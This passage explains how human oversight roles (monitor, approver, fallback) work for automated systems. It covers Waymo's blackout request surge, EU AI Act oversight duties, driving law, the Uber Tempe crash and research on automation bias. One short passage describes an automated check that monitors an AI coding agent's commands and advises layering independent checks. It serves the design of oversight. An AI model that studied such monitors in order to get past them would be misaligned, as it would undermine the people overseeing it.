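| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the Saturday before. It believes it missed many others because its staff were too busy to record them.

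Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overwhelmed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both its cars and the hotline. But the hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

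Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation partly supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. But the cars were designed to stop and wait for an answer, so their design was also a weak point.

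Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in the order they arrived.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help should count as Level 4. He argues that Level 3 might describe it better, since a Level 4 system must reach a safe state on its own. By that reasoning, the cars were relying on a human fallback, although Waymo had staffed the job for approvers.

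### Why average demand is a poor guide

In the earlier example, ten assistants could answer ten requests a minute and usually received six. If a power cut raises demand to 18 a minute for half an hour, the queue grows by eight requests a minute and reaches 240, so a new request waits 24 minutes. When demand returns to normal, the assistants can reduce the queue by only four requests a minute, so they need another hour to catch up. This kind of lag may help explain why incident reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, though the traffic itself also took time to clear.

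If such a surge happened once a month, it would raise average demand from 6 requests a minute to only 6.008, so a company that based its staffing on the average would hardly notice it.

The underlying problem is correlation, the tendency of vehicles to need help at the same time. Suppose n vehicles each need help for a fraction p of the time, and the correlation between any two vehicles' needs is r. The number needing help at once has a mean of np and this standard deviation:

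√( n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) r] )

If 1,000 vehicles each need help 0.6% of the time, an average of 6 need it at any moment. If their needs are independent, the standard deviation is 2.4, and ten assistants are usually enough. If the correlation between any two vehicles' needs is 0.01, the average stays at 6 but the standard deviation rises to 8.1. An analyst comparing two vehicles would probably never notice a correlation that weak.

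A larger fleet does not solve this. With ten times as many vehicles, the standard deviation would fall from 41% of the mean to 13% if requests were independent, but only from 135% to 129% if r were 0.01. As the fleet grows, a shared pool becomes more efficient on ordinary days but remains almost as exposed to surges in requests from a common cause.

Keeping enough assistants on duty for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so companies also try to reduce requests during a surge. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. Zoox says it monitors its assistants' workload and, when needed, brings in more assistants or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Zoox's approach should work whatever causes the surge, whereas Waymo's blackout marking addresses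 only power cuts. Neither would help if the wireless network failed, since cars would then have to reach safety without any assistant.

A developer's agents can also fail together, because they often share a model, a code-hosting service and a test server. If the test server breaks and seven agents ask for help at once, the last agent will wait 18 minutes even if each request takes only three minutes to handle. Repairing the server might resolve all seven requests at once, but the developer must first recognise that they share a cause. If the agents share a misunderstanding that none of them detects, the developer will receive no requests for help.

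## How law and blame divide the roles

Laws on AI and automated driving set out what the people around a system must do and who is liable when it does harm. Some of these laws give a person a role without making sure that anyone could fill it. After an accident, prosecutors and the public judge that person by what the role formally required.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. A developer's coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

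The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, where appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives the role that mainly needs each one.

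| What the overseer must be able to do | Role |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Monitor |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Monitor and approver |
| Interpret the output correctly | Approver |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Approver |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Monitor |

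Article 14 largely leaves out the fallback role. Its list doesn't require the overseer to be able to do the system's work after stopping it. The article also doesn't require the system to request help when it can't handle a situation, or guarantee anyone a minimum amount of time to respond.

Deployers have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they remain free to organise their own staff. A deployer could have its overseer approve every output, watch a live feed or wait for an alarm, and any of these arrangements could count as human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could object to a poor choice, but the Act contains no list of roles to compare that choice with.

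The Act is more exact about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes both approvers. If each rejected 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop 84% (1 − 0.4²). The real figure would probably be lower, because both see the same misleading resemblance and each knows the other is checking. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

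### When the rules take effect

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, this amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030.

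One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply are late. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at Oxford, warned on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that under a checklist approach, an employer could hand its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that errors and bias are bad, and tick a box. To find out whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. Laux added that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. An overseer who can't do the job may therefore leave the public less cautious than they would be with no overseer.

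### A duty to be aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier EU law that explicitly named a cognitive bias. The Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The two argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the overseer's workload, training and working environment, which also affect how far people over-rely on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty, because "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, though the Act doesn't say so outright.

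Enforcement would also be difficult. A single bad decision rarely shows that the overseer deferred to the machine, since people make the same mistakes unaided. Re-running the decision as an experiment would probably cost too much. A court would therefore most likely rely on psychologists who had examined the working conditions and the records, including how quickly the overseer decided each case.

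Sometimes nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider sees a sign of unfairness if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, yet an overseer could reasonably judge it fair because interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An investigator who saw only that the overseer accepted the list could not tell whether the overseer agreed with it or accepted it because of automation bias.

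Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. They argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so providers should have to take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. The evidence on AI agents supports this as policy, since developers who knew of security problems with agents did not check more carefully than those who didn't. It is less certain that a court would interpret the word "aware" as requiring such measures. Pressure to reduce automation bias could also lead overseers to reject good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions concern.

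### What the data protection supervisor adds

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, looks more closely at what goes wrong in practice. The paper sets out assumptions that organisations make about oversight and explains why they are often false. Organisations assume, for example, that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, that overseers know what they are supposed to do, and that they have the authority to do it. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it can't fill the gaps in the Act.

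Its Polish example shows all the formal parts of oversight failing together. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. By law, advisers were approvers with the authority to override the program. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. As a result, many advisers could do little except approve the program's decisions.

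The guidance recommends that organisations define the overseer's responsibilities, allow enough time for review and train people on real examples of the system failing. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decision is automated and protect people accordingly. The EDPS also suggests that overseers record their own judgment before seeing the system's, where time permits. This would give an investigator some of the evidence of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier found hard to obtain.

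The EDPS calls everyone who oversees a system an "operator". The word covers both the Polish advisers, who had to judge one case at a time, and the safety driver of a self-driving car, who had to watch the road continuously. An organisation could follow the guidance and still not decide whether its overseer has to notice problems unprompted.

### Why driving law is more exact

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads, and treats the driver as a fallback. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it normally can't begin until at least ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching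 that point if nobody takes over.

Ten seconds is longer than most takeover times in experiments, but some people need more. If a driver doesn't take over in time, the regulation requires the car to stop. It also requires the car to check that the fallback is available. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver could respond, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it issues a warning, followed by a transition demand if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds.

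The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this division in criminal law. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who could drive it but isn't driving because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. They are not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whether or not they have responded.

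On a "no-user-in-charge" journey, everyone inside is a passenger, and a licensed operator, normally a company, must oversee the trip and deal with problems. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. This offence is meant to prevent the most dangerous mistake a monitor can make, believing they are a fallback or a passenger.

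The UK government announced in June 2025 that it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and permit small-scale pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers in late 2026 still cannot rely on the user-in-charge immunity. Much of the detail also depends on further regulations.

Driving law can be this precise because it covers one task. The EU AI Act covers uses from exam marking to medical devices, and a ten-second rule would make no sense for most of them. But a law on AI could still require each deployer to answer the questions that Regulation 157 answers for driving, by stating who has to notice a problem, how long they have, and what the system does if they fail to respond.

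### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) calls her the "vehicle operator", but she had a monitor's job. The car drove itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop. Vasquez had to oversee the system, watch the road and take control in an emergency.

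The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg at 45 mph.

| Time before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives in the right-hand lane | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
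| About 1 second | Continues towards Herzberg | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Uber had designed the system to rely on the person, rather than brake hard, when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. With 1.2 seconds left, even an instant request to take over would have been useless to someone who wasn't already watching, since average takeover times in experiments are more than twice as long. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, without fully replacing them.

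Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two. The NTSB acknowledged that a new tablet display had made monitoring simpler, but found that removing the second person gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. As an illustration, if each monitor looks away 20% of the time and their lapses are independent, two monitors leave the road unwatched 4% of the time. Two people may relax because they trust each other, but it is also harder to watch a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

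Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez throughout. It could have used the recordings to check whether its test drivers were following procedures, but it rarely did. According to Fortune, the unit running the tests also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its test drivers and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

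After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, began checking drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Who faced charges

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. By early November 2019, Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors had not charged the company or its officials. The NTSB adopted its conclusions on November 19, so they can't explain the decision not to charge, although Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* places that decision after the NTSB's conclusions. In any case, the NTSB does not assign legal blame.

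Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, NHPR, 2023).

Because of the plea, no jury decided what she had been looking at. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and the NTSB found that she was looking down at where she had put the phone. Her lawyers said the show was only playing in the background and she was reading a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work. If they were right, Uber had given its only monitor a second task that took her eyes off the road, and her share of the blame would be smaller.

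### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when a complex system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EDPS). She argues that this happens even when the person had little control over what went wrong.

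Laux gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 as an example. People at first blamed the pilots and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

The outcome in Tempe fits the first half of Elish's claim. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person nearest to the crash, and not the engineers who had decided that the car would not brake hard in the last second or the managers who had decided that one person was enough. But Vasquez did not take all the blame. The NTSB criticised Uber at length, and the company paid a settlement and changed how it tested.

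The second half fits less well. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, and the NTSB found that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. One question in the Arizona article is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when a self-driving car endangers someone. That would be a strong defence if Vasquez had been a fallback, because the car never requested a takeover. But a monitor should have been watching during the several seconds before an instant response became necessary.

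Vasquez lacked support in staying attentive. She was alone on a repetitive route, with a system that usually worked and an employer that seldom checked on her. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it from some of its drivers, whoever it hired.

### The case for holding the individual responsible

Vasquez still bears some blame. She chose to stream a television show, which the vigilance decrement does not explain, and the NTSB found that she had put her phone in place at the start of the trip. Tiredness, impairment and lack of experience were not factors. She had accepted a job whose main purpose was to protect people like Herzberg, who had no say in the test.

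Penalties may also change behaviour. A test driver who knows that watching a show could lead to a criminal record has one more reason to put the phone away. Penalties work best against deliberate acts, because no threat can keep a person alert for hours. Blaming the driver need not excuse the company, since both can be at fault for the same death.

Asking whether a different, conscientious person in the seat would have braked in time is a fairer test than asking who was closest. If nine out of ten such people would have, the individual's conduct mattered a great deal, but if only three would have, the company had designed a job that most people would fail. For Tempe, the NTSB's finding suggests that most people who were watching would have had a good chance of braking in time. It doesn't show how many would still have been watching after months of uneventful laps, which is the part Uber controlled.

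The two kinds of fault therefore seem compatible here. Vasquez was responsible for the phone, and Uber was responsible for relying almost entirely on one unsupervised person to protect against a system it expected to fail. The criminal law dealt only with Vasquez. Koopman similarly distinguishes mistakes that people should not have made, such as turning up drunk and evading the employer's checks, from mistakes that follow from bad procedures. He considers it unjust to scapegoat someone whose job made an error inevitable.

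### Whether remote assistants are responsible for safety

Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so the nearest human may be a remote assistant hundreds of miles away. The industry's view is that these assistants have no responsibility for safety, which Koopman traces to a 2023 document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of self-driving technology companies. The document says remote assistance may help with some tasks but "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task).

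That sentence is sensible as a rule for designers, because a car that needs an answer from a distant office to avoid a collision is badly designed. But it is doubtful as a description of what assistants do, since Koopman says their mistakes have already triggered incidents on the road.

A company can reply that the car is still in charge of the driving, whatever the assistant answers. Koopman objects that a computer is not a legal person and owes no duty of care to other road users, so assigning responsibility to it can leave nobody accountable. He calls this "accountability laundering".

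According to Koopman, companies use the consortium's position to justify employing assistants overseas and to resist rules that would treat those assistants like drivers. He wants states and cities to keep the power to regulate everyone whose decisions affect safety, whatever level of automation the company claims for its cars.

A better argument for the industry's position is that assistants could become the next moral crumple zone if the law treated them as drivers. An assistant sees what the car's cameras show, answers the question the car sends and may have only seconds to do it. Prosecutors would find it easier to identify the employee who clicked "proceed" than the engineer who decided what the screen would show. Exempting assistants from responsibility would protect them from this, provided the company accepted that responsibility instead.

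Koopman's proposal avoids most of this problem because it separates compensation from individual fault. A person hurt by a robotaxi would have the same remedy as someone hurt by a human driver, without first having to prove whether the software or an employee was to blame. The manufacturer and the operating company could then divide the cost between themselves. Britain's system of licensed operators similarly makes an organisation answerable for overseeing a journey with no user-in-charge.

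Assistants would still owe reasonable care in their answers. An assistant who tells a car that a light is green without looking at the picture has made their own mistake. But if the picture was too dark to read, or a blackout left hundreds of cars waiting for the same few assistants, most of the fault lies with the company that set up the job.

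## How to assign the roles in an AI deployment

The EU's AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own overseers, so each deployer has to decide which parts of a job go to the AI system and which to people, and what role each person holds. Engineers call this function allocation. For example, an online shop could let an AI agent read refund requests, decide whether to grant them and pay the money, or it could keep some of those steps for its staff.

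### From Fitts's list to four stages

The best-known early method uses the Fitts list, which appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. It lists six things that people did better than the machines of the day: noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgment. It also lists five that machines did better, including fast and precise responses, repetitive work and deduction. Taken literally, the method gives each function to whichever does it better.

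Much of the human half of the list is out of date, since an AI agent can recognise patterns and can recall far more facts than a clerk. But an updated list would still compare people and machines one function at a time and leave out what job remains for the person. If the refund agent handles routine requests better than the clerk, it gets those requests and the clerk is left watching a screen, which people do badly.

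*Adaptive automation* describes two other traditional strategies. One, which Bainbridge criticized, is to automate everything possible and leave people the rest. The other is to give each function to the person or the machine, whichever is cheaper. Neither takes account of the person, who may ask, "Am I supposed to be responsible for this function ..."

All three strategies also fix the roles in advance, whereas airline pilots change them during a flight. Pilots usually control both the course and the vertical path at takeoff. They may hand the vertical path to the automation during the climb and the course as well in cruise, then take one of them back for the descent.

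In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages, which a designer can automate to different degrees.

| Stage | What it covers | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting and filtering facts | Finds the order, the delivery record and the customer's photos |
| Information analysis | Working out what the facts mean | Concludes that the parcel arrived damaged |
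| Decision selection | Choosing what to do | Proposes a refund of $80 |
| Action implementation | Doing it | Pays $80 to the customer's card |

The degree of automation is measured on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Most human oversight falls in between. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

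Levels 5 and 6 differ most when nobody answers, because a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system acts. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people working with autonomous agents identified more targets correctly at either level than when working manually. But a refund clerk may have gone home, so level 5 is safer for payments that the shop can't get back.

### What more automation costs when it fails

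Onnasch and colleagues asked in a 2014 meta-analysis what happens as a system does more of the work. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of one stage or extended to a later stage. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by automation and by performance, and measured how far the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

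τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. An experiment with three conditions has three pairs to compare, so if performance improves with more automation in two pairs and gets worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
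| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

If there were no ties, these figures would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three out of four pairs while the automation worked, and worse in about two out of three after it failed. The fall in workload could be due to chance.

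The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation. A clerk who reads that a parcel arrived damaged and then decides what to refund gets much more practice at the decision a fallback would have to make than a clerk who sees only "Refund $80?"

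The meta-analysis found no moderate level of automation that brings the benefits without the drawbacks, so the choice depends on how often failures happen and how much they cost. Suppose that letting the agent decide saves the shop $2 per request but makes each failure $150 more expensive, because staff who are less familiar with the work take longer to recover. Automating the decision saves money only if fewer than 1.3% of requests go wrong (2 / 150).

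The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited. It comes from at most nine of the 18 experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. The method counted whether differences were statistically significant, which gives little idea of their size. Most participants were students, and none of the experiments trained people on automation failures beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts.

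Other laboratory studies found similar results. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people with less automation in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that when a computer located and identified targets, people responded faster on a separate monitoring task if they made the final decision to release a weapon than if the computer made that decision too.

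### Separate people for separate roles

Airlines divide the work between two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, often through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the path and the other pilot's actions, and usually handles the radio. To notice a departure from the plan, the monitor has to know what the other pilot intends. Johnson, in *Human Error and Group Work*, quotes research in which captains of crews that made fewer errors voiced more of their plans, though this is only a correlation.

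The shop could copy this by having one clerk handle difficult requests and another watch the agent. It would have to pay a second salary, and the second person might add little. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared pairs with individuals, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details.

In that experiment, 48 students worked alone on a simple flight simulation and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

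This result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. If the two members of a pair had missed events independently, an overall average of 1.85 would imply about 2.6 misses for individuals and 1.1 for pairs (2.6 × 2.6 / 6). With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, but probably not a gap of half an event.

The experiment also didn't test separate roles. Both members of a pair were responsible for noticing every event, so each could rely on the other to watch, and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems at the same time. A fairer test would make one person solely responsible for catching what the aid missed and give that person nothing else to do. Still, professional pilots flying in pairs made the same kinds of error in a companion study, although that study included no solo pilots for comparison.

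Participants whose training covered both kinds of error, following wrong instructions and missing events, followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "verify" to the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

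A second person is probably worth paying for only if their duty is distinct and they can't assume that a colleague has already checked. If two clerks must approve a very large refund, each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

### One person who returns to manual work

A shop with only one clerk can have that person regularly do some of the agent's work by hand. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this over three 30-minute sessions, using the tasks from the 1993 complacency experiment, with automation monitoring the engine gauges.

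In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did so. A control group left the gauges to the automation throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The first two groups detected significantly more after the manual period.

It isn't clear why this works. Ten minutes of manual work may refresh people's knowledge of the gauges or just remind them that engines fail. The experiment ended after another 40 minutes of automation, so it can't show how often a workplace should repeat the exercise.

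The main drawback of returning work to people is the time it takes. If the agent handles 340 small refunds a day and the clerk needs four minutes for each, doing a tenth of them by hand takes about two and a quarter hours. The manual work also gives the clerk the unaided practice that a fallback needs. People can lose track of who is doing what at each switch, so each one needs an explicit transfer. Returning the work only to people who are overlooking the agent's failures would take less time, but the shop would have to plant errors to find out who they are.

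Automation can also adapt the other way, by helping when a person falls behind. Parasuraman (2009) reports that people supervising several vehicles noticed more changes and had a lower workload when automation stepped in after their detection had dropped than when it didn't adapt to them. But bored and overloaded monitors both miss things, and a bored one may need more to do while an overloaded one needs less, so a system that reacts only to misses could make either problem worse.

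### A machine as monitor

People are poor at watching for rare failures, so a deployer can give that job to a second automated system and keep the person as an approver or a fallback. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and its automated check blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers refused.

Another experiment in Skitka's report to NASA measured how such a monitor affects its users. Eighty students did the flight simulation alone, half of them with the automated aid. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But they were much more likely to miss the six events that the aid failed to announce. They missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had to watch for themselves.

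Participants who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. They were supposed to be monitors who used the aid for help, but some seem to have acted as approvers who waited for it to flag something.

A deployer should assume the machine is the only monitor, measure how often it misses failures, and decide whether that rate is acceptable. If it isn't, adding a second check that works differently from the first will probably help more than telling the person to stay alert. Two checks built on the same AI model may miss the same failures.

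### A system that reaches a safe state alone

Some systems can do without a fallback, at least for a while. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, and the refund agent can hold the payment and tell the customer to expect a delay. This design is the only one of the four that works when nobody is there, so it is the best choice wherever waiting does little harm.

It is hard to decide what counts as safe. Waymo's cars blocked traffic, and in one case an ambulance, when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut. A frozen refund is a nuisance to most customers but a serious problem for one who needs the $900 to pay rent. The shop therefore has to decide how long it can leave each kind of request frozen.

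A system may also need to act to keep people safe. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning of high ground but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended to descend. The aircraft crashed. *Adaptive automation* argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. The argument is convincing where two commands plainly conflict, but automatic action would be harder to justify where the system had to guess what the person wanted.

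### Checking that a person can fill the role

Giving someone a role does not make them able to perform it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that nobody considers.
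- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

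Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, and that all four are necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight. In practice, each condition is a matter of degree and can change during a shift; a clerk who is alert at nine may not be by eleven. The conditions are probably more useful for diagnosing problems with a role than for certifying that it works.

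Making people formally accountable may not make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated trips and made some of them formally accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people.

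Overseers also need to know what their task is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three computer scientists or psychologists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for undeserved points where the AI seemed weak, or concentrating on borderline grades.

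These participants wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. They designed paper interfaces to provide these things. The workshops show what a few overseers want, but nobody measured whether the interfaces would help them catch more errors. Even so, the shop shouldn't tell a clerk to "check the agent's work" without explaining how.

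Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording such details, including each overseer's authority, the signals they receive, how often they check and how they should intervene. It also separates people who correct individual outputs from those who track trends and redesign the system, and from those who enforce legal duties. The clerk who corrects one refund may not be able to notice that the agent has been getting worse since spring, so the shop should have someone else track trends. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It exposed gaps in the plans, but this is weaker evidence that the template works than a fall in harm would be.

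Mitchell and colleagues want the agent's developers to add pauses at important points and help overseers regain their grasp of the situation. They want deployers to rotate staff, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue.

### A role table for the refund agent

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes matching an AI system's authority to the risk. The system could act alone on low-risk routine work, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision when the risk is high. The paper counts basic customer support as low-risk. But refunding $2,000 to a new card is much riskier than refunding $20 to the card used for the purchase, so a shop should assign roles by action rather than by job.

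Suppose the shop receives 400 requests a day, at all hours, and promises to settle each within three working days. One clerk works from nine to five, and a team lead handles what the clerk can't. All the figures in this example are invented. A first draft of the roles might look like this:

| | Refund up to $100, original card | Refund over $100, original card | Refund to a different card | Refusal of a refund |
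|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The agent | The agent, after approval | The clerk, with facts the agent has gathered | The agent, after approval |
| Who must notice trouble? | The clerk, by watching a live list of payments | The clerk, from the case file | The clerk, while handling the case | The clerk, from the case file |
| Who is asked? | Nobody | The clerk | The team lead, if the clerk has doubts | The clerk |
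| Who takes over? | The clerk | The clerk | The team lead, if the clerk is away | The clerk |
| Within what time? | Three working days, if the agent stops | Four working hours | One working day | One working day |
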